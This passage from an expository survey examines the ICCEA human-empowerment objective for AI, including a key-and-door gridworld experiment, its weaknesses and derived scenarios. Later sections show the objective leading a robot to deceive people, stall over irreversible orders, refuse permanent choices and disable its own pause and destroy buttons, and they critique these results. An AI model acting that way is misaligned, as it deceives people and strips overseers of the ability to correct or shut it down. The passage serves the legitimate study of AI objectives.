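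A longer horizon would allow for delegation. Suppose the person's action is a whole request and the outcome is a finished program. If they are equally likely to want any of 1,000 programs and always get the one they ask for, a single request carries about 10 bits. Writing every line themselves could carry far more, because it involves many small choices, but they would find most of those choices a chore. Counting bits doesn't distinguish the decisions a person wants to make from the ones they would rather avoid.

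Asking users doesn't fully settle the matter either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might disempower people. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The researchers suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide, but that the result may also reflect a "robust human desire to defer". They believe a small but meaningful number of people would later regret such interactions.

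Deference can also grow over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains real control as its user stops questioning it. Empower could contribute to this if its developers kept retraining it on code written with its help. Programmers who accept its suggestions would come to write more predictable code, so the threshold would assign more of it to the assistant.

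## A robot that fetches a key, unlocks a door and steps aside

The formula for empowerment contains no goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead reward a robot for the number of different goals a person could reach, with more weight on goals the person could reach reliably. This reward doesn't require knowing which goal the person has.

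An experiment tested this in a small gridworld. A simulated person wants to get to a green square, but the way is blocked by a locked door that the person can't open. The robot can pick up a key, unlock the door, and get in the person's way. It has no information about the green square. After training, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside.

### Goals as events

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as an event, such as "the person is in the top left cell" or "the lamp is on", and represent it by the set of states in which it has happened. The person gets a reward of 1 for reaching a state in the set and nothing otherwise, so the expected reward, $V$, is the probability that the person reaches the goal. Because $V$ can't exceed 1, this avoids a familiar problem when economists add up people's utilities, where someone can dominate the calculation by caring enormously about something.

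For $V$ to be a probability, the person must not collect the reward for the same goal twice. In a grid, where people can leave a cell and come back, this means counting only the first arrival. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build this into the definition. There, $V$ is 1 if the goal already holds, 0 if the run has ended without it, and otherwise

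$$V(s,g) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',g)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is the person's discount factor. Strictly speaking, $V$ is therefore a discounted probability. At $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a cell that the person is sure to reach in ten steps has a $V$ of 0.90.

The designer supplies the list of possible goals. Every possible outcome must fulfil at least one of them, because the robot's reward would be infinitely negative if the person couldn't reach any. In the experiment, the list contained every open cell in the grid. The robot calculates $V$ for every cell on the list and, unlike an assistant that uses goal inference, doesn't estimate which one the person wants.

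### A cautious and fallible person

How likely someone is to reach a goal depends on what they would do if they were pursuing it, so the robot needs a model of the person. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each goal, the model works out how good each action looks to the person. The person has fixed expectations about what other people will do, and assumes that the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out.
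2. With some probability $\nu$, the person acts out of habit. Otherwise, they are Boltzmann-rational, with $\beta$ setting how consistently they choose better actions over worse ones.
3. The robot calculates $V$ from this behaviour, but with its own actual policy in place of the worst case.

If one action is sure to reach the goal and the other is sure to miss it, a person with $\beta = 5$ who never acts out of habit picks the right one 99.3% of the time. If they act out of habit a tenth of the time, and habit favours neither action, this drops to 94.4%. Heitzig and Potham suggest values of $\beta$ between about 3 and 7, based on people making mistakes between 5% and 0.1% of the time.

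They include the worst-case assumption because it gives the robot a reason to commit openly to what it will do, and they don't defend it as realistic. In the grid with the door, a robot doing its worst would never fetch the key, so while the door is locked, the modelled person sees no way to reach anything behind it and has no reason to wait nearby. The robot still counts its own future help when it calculates $V$, but it assumes the person doesn't expect that help.

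### Counting the goals

The person's power adds up these probabilities after raising each to a power $\zeta$:

$$W = \log_2 X, \qquad X = \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham call $W$ "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power, or ICCEA power. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for sure has $\log_2 k$ bits of ICCEA power, just as with empowerment in a deterministic world.

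The exponent $\zeta$ controls how much reliability matters. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. The first person has two goals with $V = 1$, and the second has four with $V = 0.5$. At $\zeta = 1$, both have one bit. At $\zeta = 2$, the first still has one bit, but the second has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

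In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose much of this formula for convenience. Their 2026 paper derives it from a list of conditions. For example, adding a goal that the person can't reach must leave their power unchanged, and their total power across two unconnected situations must be the sum of their power in each. A more debatable condition requires that power increases when an already likely goal becomes more likely at the expense of an unlikely one. This condition forces $\zeta$ above 1, but none of the conditions determines its exact value.

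Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$ because it makes the scale symmetrical around zero. With four possible outcomes, each of them a goal, someone who can bring about any of the four has 2 bits. If the same outcome happens whatever they do, they have 0 bits. If chance picks one of the four whatever they do, they have $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{16}) = -2$ bits. This is the position of the leader on slippery ice, who had 2 bits of entropic choice and no empowerment. Under ICCEA power, the leader scores lower than someone with no choice, so a robot using this measure would have a strong reason to spread sand.

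### How the measure relates to empowerment

At $\zeta = 1$, the ICCEA power of a fully rational person is never less than their one-step empowerment, provided that each possible outcome is a goal. The proof uses the description of empowerment as a radius. A fully rational person pursuing outcome $s'$ takes the action most likely to produce it, so $V(s')$ is the highest probability that any action gives to $s'$. Dividing every $V(s')$ by their sum $X$ gives a probability distribution $q$. No action $a$ can produce $s'$ with a probability above $V(s') = X\,q(s')$, so

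$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,q\big) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s' \mid a)}{q(s')} \le \log_2 X = W.$$

Every action's outcomes therefore lie within a distance $W$ of $q$. Empowerment is the smallest such radius over all possible centres, so it is at most $W$.

With the switch that sets a lamp correctly 90% of the time, "on" and "off" each have a $V$ of 0.9. ICCEA power is then $\log_2 1.8 = 0.85$ bits, compared with 0.53 bits of empowerment. At $\zeta = 2$, ICCEA power is 0.70 bits and bounds a stricter version of empowerment, which subtracts the remaining uncertainty twice and is only 0.06 bits for the lamp.

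Heitzig and Potham proved this for a single choice and conjecture that something similar holds for sequences of choices. The bound also fails for people who make mistakes, because ICCEA power, unlike empowerment, takes those mistakes into account. Someone with two perfectly reliable buttons has one bit of empowerment, but if they press the wrong one 20% of the time, their ICCEA power at $\zeta = 1$ is $\log_2 1.6 = 0.68$ bits.

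The two measures can rank situations quite differently even for a fully rational person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared how the measures ordered the 50 states in their 1,000 random environments, with $\zeta = 1$ and every outcome a goal. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.58.

Empowerment and ICCEA power disagree most in the example of the useless switches. A robot maximising empowerment would connect the switches rather than make four goals attainable. If only those four goals are on the list, ICCEA power is 2 bits when the robot helps and minus infinity when it connects the switches, so a robot maximising ICCEA power would help.

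This depends entirely on the list of goals. With seven switches and three steps, the person can flip up to three switches, which allows 64 final settings. If each final setting were also a goal, a fully rational person would have 6 bits with the switches connected. With the robot's help, they would have only $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, for the four original goals and the option of reaching none. ICCEA power therefore avoids the mistake only if someone has kept the switches off the list of goals, just as empowerment avoids it only if someone has left them out of the state.

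### From several people's power to one reward

The robot's reward at each step combines the power of everyone it might affect:

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta},$$

where $X_h$ is the sum over goals for person $h$. The reward is always negative and gets closer to zero as people gain power. Because $X_h$ is in the denominator, people with little power contribute most of the total, so the robot gains most by helping them.

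Suppose the robot has 4 bits of power to divide between two people, with $\xi = 1$. Giving each person 2 bits makes the sum $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5$. Giving all 4 bits to one person makes it $\tfrac1{16} + 1 = 1.06$, which is worse. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually divide a resource equally if power grows in proportion to the resource or more slowly. If power grows much faster than proportionally, concentrating the resource can be better. For example, if power is the square of a person's share and there is one unit to divide, the robot gives everything to one person.

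Setting $\xi = 1$ also protects a person's last binary choice. If two people have one bit each, the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. If the robot takes away the first person's choice, that person's term alone rises to 1. The other person's term is always above zero, so the sum is above 1 however much power they gain. When people have more options, the robot will trade one person's options for another's. For example, taking one option from a person who has 100 is worthwhile if it gives two more to someone else with 100, or five more to someone with 200.

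The protection also weakens as more people benefit. If three people have one bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking away the first person's choice and raising the other two to 3 bits lowers the sum to $1 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = 1.25$, so the robot would do it. Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot won't take away a person's last choice to benefit $k$ other people who start with one bit each if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. At $\xi = 1$, this protects against gains to only one other person. Protecting someone against the combined gains of eight billion people would take a $\xi$ of about 33, and the robot would then ignore almost everyone except the least powerful.

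The exponent $\eta$ discourages the robot from trading power at one time for power at another. Suppose that in one plan, two people have 1 and 2 bits now and swap places at the next step, so the sum is 0.75 both times. In a second plan, both have 1 bit now and 2 bits at the next step, so the sum is 1 and then 0.5. The robot raises each sum to $\eta$ and prefers the plan with the lower total. Before discounting, both plans total 1.5 at $\eta = 1$. At $\eta = 1.1$, the first totals 1.457 and the second 1.467, so the robot slightly prefers the first.

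Finally, the robot chooses among its actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \big(-Q(s,a)\big)^{-\beta_r},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total reward it expects from action $a$. A higher $\beta_r$ makes it favour the best action more strongly. Heitzig and Potham deliberately keep $\beta_r$ finite. Any formula for power will miss something, and a robot that maximises the formula completely might drive the missing part to an extreme.

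The repeated use of powers has a purpose too. If some new risk halves every $V$, then every reward changes by the same factor and the robot's choices stay the same. These were the settings in the experiment:

| Parameter | Value | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| $\zeta$ | 2 | Reliable goals count for more |
| $\xi$ | 1 | People with little power count for more |
| $\eta$ | 1.1 | Steady power over time counts for more |
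| $\beta_r$ | 5 | The robot favours its best action more strongly |
| $\gamma_h$, $\gamma_r$ | 0.99 | The person's distant goals, and their distant future power, count for more |

### Why unlocking the door pays

With only one person, $\xi$ and $\eta$ combine into a single exponent, and the reward is $U = -X^{-1.1}$. Suppose the person can reach four cells with certainty while the door is locked and eight once it is open. If we ignore walking time, opening the door raises $X$ from 4 to 8 and $U$ from $-0.218$ to $-0.102$.

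If the robot does nothing, it collects −0.218 at every step, and the discounted total is $-0.218/(1-0.99) = -21.8$. If it opens the door after ten steps, the total is

$$-0.218\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{10}}{0.01} - 0.102\cdot\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.01} = -2.1 - 9.2 = -11.3.$$

Picking up the key doesn't change the person's options in this calculation, so its value comes entirely from opening the door later. Unlike the agent that fetched a key for its own use, this robot gets no reward for its own options.

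If the robot unlocks the door but then stays in the doorway, the person can still reach only four cells and the robot still ends up with −21.8. The longer it waits before moving, the less it gains. In the earlier Door grid, the assistant had to stand still on a switch to let the leader through. Here the robot earns more by moving away, and neither case needs a separate rule.

This is a simplification, because $V$ already includes help that the robot is going to give. A robot on its way to the key therefore adds to the person's power. If the robot will open the door in ten steps and the person then walks straight through, each cell behind the door has a $V$ of about 0.90 from the start. This raises the person's $X$ from 4 to 7.27 and improves the total for opening the door from −11.3 to −10.2.

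Including the coming help in $V$ also gives the robot much less reason to open the door promptly. Opening it one step later lowers the reward by only 0.012, compared with 0.105 in the simple version. The robot still does far better by opening the door than by never opening it.

### Training the person, then the robot

In a small world where no state recurs, a computer can solve these equations exactly by working backwards from the end. In the gridworld, people and robots can return to where they were, so Heitzig and Potham used Q-learning with a table that stores a value for every state and action, and split the training into two phases.

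In the first phase, the simulated person practised reaching each cell, while the robot learned to do whatever was worst for them. The researchers sped this up with a shaped reward, which pays for getting closer to the goal:

$$U' = U + \gamma_h \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is minus the number of rows and columns between the person and the goal. Moving from five cells away to four earns $-3.96 + 5 = 1.04$, while standing still earns 0.05. A standard theorem guarantees that this kind of shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best for an agent learning alone. It affected only the model of the person and wasn't part of the robot's reward.

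In the second phase, the researchers kept the person's behaviour fixed and trained the robot. At each new state, the program estimated how likely the person was to reach each cell under the robot's current policy, combined these estimates into $U$, and updated the robot's table. The person's goal had a 1% chance of changing at each step, so it lasted about 100 steps on average.

The second phase is circular because the robot's policy affects $V$, which affects the reward, which changes the policy. A robot that never opens the door will correctly estimate that the person can't get through. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less certain about the second. Even the model of the person can have several solutions. In a two-state example in their supplement, someone who expects to choose well later sees more value in choosing well now, so optimistic and pessimistic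 expectations can each be self-fulfilling.

In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, unlock it and then move out of the way. The designers had given it the ability to carry a key and unlock a door, but no reward for doing either.

### How far five runs go

All five runs succeeded, but they used the same map and the same simulated person, and five runs is a small sample. A method that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

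A more serious limitation is that Heitzig and Potham didn't compare their objective with any other. A much simpler reward would probably have produced the same behaviour. Going from four reachable cells to eight raises the person's ordinary empowerment from 2 bits to 3, and also raises a plain count of the places they could end up, like the one AvE used. Moving out of the doorway raises both measures too. The experiment shows that ICCEA power is enough to get a door unlocked, but not that its added complexity is needed.

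Most of those features had little effect on this map. With only one person present, the robot never had to divide power fairly or protect anyone's last remaining option. The preference for reliability matters most when a robot can offer either a few dependable options or many uncertain ones, and there is no such choice with a locked door. A better test would include useless switches, two people who want the same key, or a second door that opens only some of the time.

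The list of goals also made the task easier. Every open cell was a possible goal, so the list automatically included the cells behind the door, and opening the door put no other goal out of reach. If the robot had time to open only one of two doors, it would normally choose the one leading to the larger room, even if the green square was in the smaller one. Goals like "the door stays locked", which someone might also want, weren't on the list.

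Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, because a designer may split one kind of goal into many variations and list another only once. If the kitchen counts as ten goals and the garden as one, access to the whole kitchen is worth 3.32 bits and access to the garden is worth 0 bits. They suggest deriving the list mechanically from the states in the robot's model of the world. This removes one opportunity for manipulation, but it would put every setting of a useless switch back on the list. They also mention weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them and updating the weights over time, which would bring the method closer to goal inference.

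The robot also received an exploration bonus during training, which makes it harder to tell how much the power reward achieved by itself. The bonus started at 50 and shrank by 0.5% at a time, so it would fall below 0.1 only after about 1,240 reductions. The robot's entire discounted total in the worked example is between −11 and −22, so early in training the bonus probably mattered more than the person's power. This doesn't undermine the final result if the bonus had faded by then, but it may explain how the robot first discovered what the key does. The paper doesn't report any runs without the bonus.

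The stated value of $\beta_r = 5$ is also surprisingly low, because the robot chooses one step at a time. When it is ten steps from opening the door, a step in the right direction is worth only about 1% more than waiting, because waiting only delays the gain. Raising this ratio to the fifth power makes the right step just 5% more likely than waiting. To favour the right step by ten to one, $\beta_r$ would have to be about 240. If the robot could instead choose between totals of −11.3 and −21.8 in a single decision, it would pick the better one 96% of the time with $\beta_r = 5$.

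These figures come from the simplified example, so the numbers in the experiment will have been different. But a robot following the formula exactly should still have wandered a good deal on its way to the key. Heitzig and Potham report the order of the robot's actions but not how many steps it took. The robot may have taken its highest-valued action during testing, in which case the experiment didn't test the soft policy they recommend for safety. Their main text and list of settings also give different starting values for some parameters, with $\beta_r$ rising from 1 in one and from 0.1 in the other.

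The paper also doesn't say what ended a training run. This matters because $U$ is always negative, so a run that ends early has a better total than one that continues. In the worked example, a run that ended after the first step would score −0.218, far better than the total for opening the door. If runs ended when the person reached the green square, the robot would have had a reason to get the person there quickly, which would amount to a hidden task reward.

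The same property matters beyond this experiment. One of the 2026 conditions treats the end of a run as if everyone had unlimited power from then on, so a designer has to model a catastrophe as a continuing state in which everyone is powerless. If the catastrophe ends the run instead, the robot may have a reason to cause it.

### The theory since then

The 2026 paper contains no new learning experiment. It keeps the same reward but changes how the robot combines possible futures. Let $T$ be the discounted total with its minus sign removed, so lower is better. The new objective is

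$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[T^{\rho}\big].$$

At $\rho = 1$, this ranks plans as before and converts their scores to bits, so waiting forever scores −4.44 and opening the door after ten steps scores −3.49. A higher $\rho$ makes the robot avoid uncertainty about people's future power. Suppose one plan leads to a $T$ of 10 or 20 with equal probability, and another leads to 15.5 for sure. At $\rho = 1$, the robot prefers the gamble because its average, 15, is lower. At $\rho = 2$, it prefers the certain result because 15.5 squared is about 240, while the squares of 10 and 20 average 250.

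The new version also no longer requires the person to expect the worst from the robot. The designer can supply any model of how people act when they have a given goal, including how they adapt to what the robot has done so far. This makes the theory more flexible, but the result depends more on that model being right. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could give a robot a "convenient" but inaccurate picture of the world. For instance, a robot that overestimates how well people understand it would also overestimate their power. They call for independent attempts to break the approach, and plan a separate paper on estimating power in worlds too large for exact calculation.

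Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, are similarly cautious. They think goal attainment is the only measure they study that gives a positive guarantee about what people can achieve, but they don't claim that maximising it is safe. They note that a robot could game the choice of goals, a problem they examine in a separate manuscript. The robot in the key-and-door experiment couldn't do this because the researchers fixed the list of goals before training.

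## Commitments, confirmations and off-switches under the same objective

A locked door tests very little of the ICCEA objective, so Heitzig and Potham derived mathematically how the same robot would behave in nine other situations, including ones where it could deceive people or disable its own off-switch. They solved some of the formulas numerically, but they have not trained a robot in any of these situations or tested the remedies they suggest for the unwelcome results. Their 2026 paper repeats several of the derivations with revised formulas. As before, $V$ is a person's chance of reaching a goal, $X$ is the sum of $V^\zeta$ over all goals, and power is $\log_2 X$ bits. The examples use $\zeta = 2$.

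### Labels, promises and norms

Suppose a robot can do task A or task B but doesn't know which one a person wants. The person has two unlabelled buttons. The robot can pick a task itself, it can label the buttons and commit to following the labels, or it can leave the buttons blank and respond to them according to a private plan.

If the robot does A, the person is certain to reach one goal but can't reach the other, so $X = 1$ and the person has 0 bits. If it labels the buttons, a person with $\beta = 5$ presses the right one 99.3% of the time, so $X = 2 \times 0.993^2 = 1.97$, or 0.98 bits. With blank buttons the person has to guess, so $X = 2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$, or −1 bit. The robot therefore labels the buttons, as long as the person would press the right one more than 71% of the time. If it couldn't label them, it would do better to choose for the person than to follow a helpful plan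 the person can't predict.

This result assumes that people act on what the robot has bound itself to do and can't see what it privately intends. It doesn't need the more extreme assumption that people expect the worst from the robot. Heitzig and Potham get the same answer if the person thinks each response is equally likely, because the blank buttons still look alike.

Heitzig and Potham also state a general theorem that, with a perfectly rational person, a robot that always takes its best action should commit at the start to whatever policy it would have followed without a commitment. The proof seems to establish only the weaker claim that announcing a plan is never worse than following the same plan in secret. In the button game, if the person guesses between blank buttons, the robot's best secret plan is to do A whatever the person presses. Announcing that plan leaves $X$ at 1, while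 labelling the buttons raises it to nearly 2.

A robot can't explain a complicated policy in full, so it also has to decide which policies to put on a limited number of buttons. Heitzig and Potham suggest dividing the person's possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons and finding the best policy for each group. The robot then moves each goal to the button whose policy serves it best, and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.

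Social norms make behaviour predictable in much the same way. If the robot models drivers as expecting each other to keep right, it will keep right too, because collisions reduce people's power. When it meets a single driver, it will commit to the right if that driver habitually keeps right, and to either side if the driver has no habit. This depends on an accurate model of people's habits and expectations. The 2026 paper presents norm-following as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis.

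### How many options, and how often to ask

A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible. ICCEA power falls if the menu gets too long, because people make more mistakes. Suppose each of $k$ options fulfils a different goal. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the one they want with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, and their power is highest at about

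$$k = \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$ this is 6.4, so the robot offers six options.

| Options | Chance of picking the one wanted | ICCEA power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 |

This protects people from overload less than it seems to. With $\beta$ between 3 and 7, the range Heitzig and Potham suggest for people, the best menu has between 19 and about 1,100 options. At $\zeta = 2$, it is so long that the person gets what they want only slightly more than half the time. Raising $\zeta$ to 3 would halve the menu and raise that share to about two thirds. The formula also assumes that every wrong option is an equally likely mistake, however well the robot organises the menu, whereas in practice people can find one song among millions by typing its name.

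A robot can also reduce mistakes by asking for confirmation. In the model, a person orders A or B and gives the wrong order with probability $\varepsilon$. The robot commits in advance to the number of matching answers it needs, $k$, counting the original order. If an answer doesn't match, they start again. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is

$$V = \frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\varepsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\big(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k - \varepsilon^k\big)}.$$

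With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, $V$ is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks once. The 2025 paper reported two confirmations because its formula didn't count the time taken by the first round of questions.

A higher error rate doesn't always lead the robot to ask more questions. By the same formula, it obeys immediately if the person errs 1% of the time, asks twice at 30%, and asks only once at 48%, because at that rate the person often fails to confirm correct orders.

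The calculation treats each answer as an independent chance to make a mistake, but someone who has misunderstood what A does will confirm the wrong order every time. It also assumes that the robot's objective counts only the person's present power. A patient robot would ask more often, because the person still has a choice while the robot is asking and loses it once the robot obeys. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to obey eventually, since otherwise the person couldn't reach the goal. But it still has some incentive to stall over an irreversible order.

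### Who ends up with the power

The robot usually splits a resource equally, but it gives everything to one person when power is the square of a person's share. Some cases fall in between. If a share $m$ gives $m^2 + 0.1\ln m$ bits, the robot gives about 14% to one person and 86% to the other, because the logarithm heavily penalizes leaving anyone with almost nothing.

Heitzig and Potham think it is plausible that power grows in proportion to money. They imagine a world with many yes-or-no features, each controlled by someone who tosses a coin unless paid one unit to set it a particular way. More specific goals require more payments. In this world the robot splits the money equally, even if very specific goals get much more weight. If power grows faster than holdings, a designer can increase $\xi$, which sets how much people with little power count. In the example with squares, raising $\xi$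 from 1 to 4 is enough to restore the equal split.

None of this limits the robot's own power. Suppose it can open a series of boxes, each containing ten switches that control different features of the world. People can read the labels on four of the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the other six. The robot hands over the four readable switches because each gives the person another bit of power. It keeps the other six because they would be useless to the person and handing them over would delay opening the next box. After five boxes, the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30.

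The robot leaves its switches alone because using them would take time, and it isn't trying to gain power. If the robot had to flip all its switches before each new box would open, it would flip them. A robot doing scientific research could end up in a similar position if it alone understood most of its findings.

The example relies on the robot being unable to talk. If it could quickly explain the unreadable labels, it would have a reason to, because the person could then use those switches too. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether a robot's growing power is a problem when people's power is growing too. But the objective penalizes inequality only between people, so it doesn't stop the gap in power between people and the robot from widening.

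Some of the switches might destroy the world. The robot doesn't always take its best action, so it could flip one by mistake. If such switches became more common from box to box, it would eventually do better to stop opening boxes. A lower $\beta_r$ makes the robot more error-prone, so it should stop earlier, but it is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest using a low $\beta_r$ when the robot predicts its own future behaviour and a higher one when it acts, so that it plans as if it were more error-prone than it is.

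### When false beliefs raise people's power

In another example, two people each have one goal, and each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table gives a person's chance of reaching their goal.

| | Other person cooperates | Other person defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/6 |

Each person does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. If their expectations are correct, one defects and is certain to succeed, while the other cooperates and has a one-in-three chance. But the robot in this example can decide what each person believes. If it convinces both that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a 75% chance of succeeding.

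With correct beliefs, the defector has 0 bits of power and the cooperator has $\log_2\tfrac19 = -3.17$. With false beliefs, each has $\log_2\tfrac{9}{16} = -0.83$, so their total power rises from −3.17 to −1.66 bits. The robot's reward improves from −12.6 to −4.0 under the settings from the key-and-door experiment ($\xi = 1$, $\eta = 1.1$), so it deceives them.

Most of the gain comes from making the two people more equal. Their combined chances of success rise only from 1.33 to 1.5, and the lie lowers the chance of the person who would have defected from 100% to 75%. Heitzig and Potham say the better total might justify the manipulation, but that is hard to accept for the person it leaves worse off.

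The robot deceives people here because the measure depends on what they achieve and not on whether their beliefs are true. The example also leaves out any honest way to get people to cooperate. If the robot could help the two make a binding agreement, each would have the same 75% chance without being deceived.

As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose subtracting a penalty for the difference between what people believe about each other and how the robot's model predicts they will behave. They don't say how large the penalty should be. If it used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is at most one bit per person, its weight would have to exceed 4.3 to prevent the deception in this example. Other situations would need different weights, and the robot could still gain from lies that raised people's power by more than the penalty.

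### Withholding means of self-harm

Now suppose the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, so it slightly increases the person's power, but taking it leaves them with almost none. Let $x$ be the value of $X$ without the pill, $v$ the amount the pill adds (less than 1), and $p$ the chance per step that the person takes it. A comatose person has $X = 1$. For large $x$ and $\xi\eta = 1$, the robot provides the pill only if

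$$p \lesssim \frac{1-\gamma_r}{\gamma_r}\cdot\frac{v}{x^2}.$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $x = 100$, the limit is about $v$ in a million. One more option hardly matters to someone who already has 100, while a coma takes away nearly all their options from then on.

The rule is therefore strictest for people with the most options, and less strict for more useful tools. A tool that doubled a person's options from 100 to 200 would be acceptable if the risk of a permanent coma were below about 1 in 20,000 per step. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be even more reluctant to provide means of harming others, because it is averse to inequality.

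The formula doesn't depend on why someone would take the pill, so a person who has thought about it for years counts the same as one who takes it by accident. The same reasoning applies to any permanent choice that leaves someone with few options, however much they want it. Heitzig and Potham don't propose a specific remedy. A lower $\gamma_r$ would make the robot more permissive, but it would also make it give less weight to people's future in general.

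### Pausing and destroying the robot

Whether the robot leaves its own off-switch working depends on the same trade-off. In this model the robot has a pause button, which people can press again to restart it, and a destroy button. It can disable either one. Suppose a person has $X = 100$ with the robot's help and $X = x$ without it, and each working button adds 1. At every step there is a 1% chance that the person wants the robot paused and a 1% chance that they destroy it if they can. A typical pause therefore lasts about one step.

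With both buttons disabled, the robot receives $-1/100$ per step, for a discounted total of −1 at $\gamma_r = 0.99$. With only the pause button working, it receives $-1/101$ while active and $-1/(x+1)$ while paused. The table applies the 2026 formulas to three values of $x$, again with $\xi\eta = 1$. Totals closer to zero are better.

| Person's $X$ without the robot | Both disabled | Pause only | Both enabled |
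|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −1.000 | −1.012 | −2.162 |
| 60 | −1.000 | −0.997 | −1.325 |
| 95 | −1.000 | −0.991 | −1.017 |

The robot disables both buttons if $x$ is below about 49. Above that, it enables the pause button but still not the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. If the person were ten times less likely to destroy it, the robot would enable both buttons once $x$ passed about 92. At $x = 90$, the robot allows pausing only if people use the pause button on fewer than about one step in eleven.

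The 2025 paper put the threshold for disabling both buttons at about 1, so the robot would disable them only if people had almost no options without it. Under the 2026 formulas, the robot disables them even if people would keep nearly half their options during a pause.

These figures depend heavily on how the designer counts the pause button. The calculation counts it as one option added to 100 others. But someone who can combine pausing the robot with any other goal has twice as many options, by Heitzig and Potham's rule that power from independent choices adds up in bits. Counted this way, the robot would disable the pause button only if its help multiplied the person's options by more than about 100. The 2026 paper inconsistently labels the quantities as bits but uses them as counts in its formulas.

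A more basic problem is that the robot relies on its own estimate of how much it helps. People need an off-switch most when that estimate is wrong. In the model, people press the buttons at a fixed rate whether or not the robot is working properly, so the robot never treats a press as evidence of a fault. A robot that greatly overestimated its usefulness would be especially likely to disable both buttons.

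Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot should plan as if it might stop working at any step, with a probability greater than $1-\gamma_r$ (1% in this example). It would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it, which would also make pauses less harmful. They also suggest including a small chance that the robot becomes corrupted and starts minimising human power, which should give it a reason to let people destroy it. Heitzig and Potham haven't recalculated the button example with either change.

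### Objections to human empowerment as an objective

One supporter of the idea, commenting on the online discussion *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, argues that empowering people could stand in for the long-term part of what they value, but sees two large caveats. One is that people periodically want to spend some of their options. The commenter is fairly optimistic about this because they think spending usually converts one kind of option into another. That may be true of paying for a university course, but it's less convincing for an expensive dinner alone, and it doesn't help someone who wants to make a permanent choice.

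It also isn't clear whom to empower. People care about each other, so a person doesn't want only their own options to increase. The commenter suggests empowering humanity, or agency more broadly. Heitzig and Potham's objective covers whole populations, but they acknowledge that using it on a large scale would raise questions about population ethics and who counts as human.

Empowering people may also be dangerous if they misuse their power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes this point about alignment in general. An artificial general intelligence that faithfully pursued human goals would give people enormous power, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much. An objective that spreads power widely makes one person less likely to dominate, but it also empowers people who intend harm, unless the robot can predict what they will do.

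The objective also gives the robot a reason to change people. Heitzig and Potham note that if $\beta$ varies with circumstances, the robot will favour circumstances where $\beta$ is higher. For someone choosing from the six-option menu, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 increases their power from 1.09 to 1.94 bits. The robot could do this by teaching them to make better decisions or by pressuring them into being more single-minded, and it would get the same credit under the formula either way.

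Some of these problems would be smaller if people's power were a limit on the robot's behaviour instead of its goal. In the 2026 appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that infers what its current user wants and helps them get it, but only through actions that aren't expected to reduce people's combined long-term power. Such a robot would have no general incentive to deceive people in order to keep increasing their power. It could still refuse permanent choices, and it would need to infer goals, which the original approach was designed to avoid.

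Heitzig and Potham say the approach most needs thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make it fail. They want this to cover the training of the robot's world model, how finely that model divides the world into states, and the choice of possible goals. They also call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments. The pause button would be a good place to start, because whether the robot lets people switch it off can depend on whether the button counts as adding one option or doubling the number of options.

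## When helping one person hinders another

The assistants trained so far had only one other agent to consider, apart from a few opponents to keep away. Most real assistants would work among several people. A hospital robot that helps a nurse shares the corridors with patients and other staff, and a robot in a disabled person's home also affects their carer. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic user and researcher of assistive robots, who says that patients won't regularly use a device unless it makes their caregiver's life much easier.

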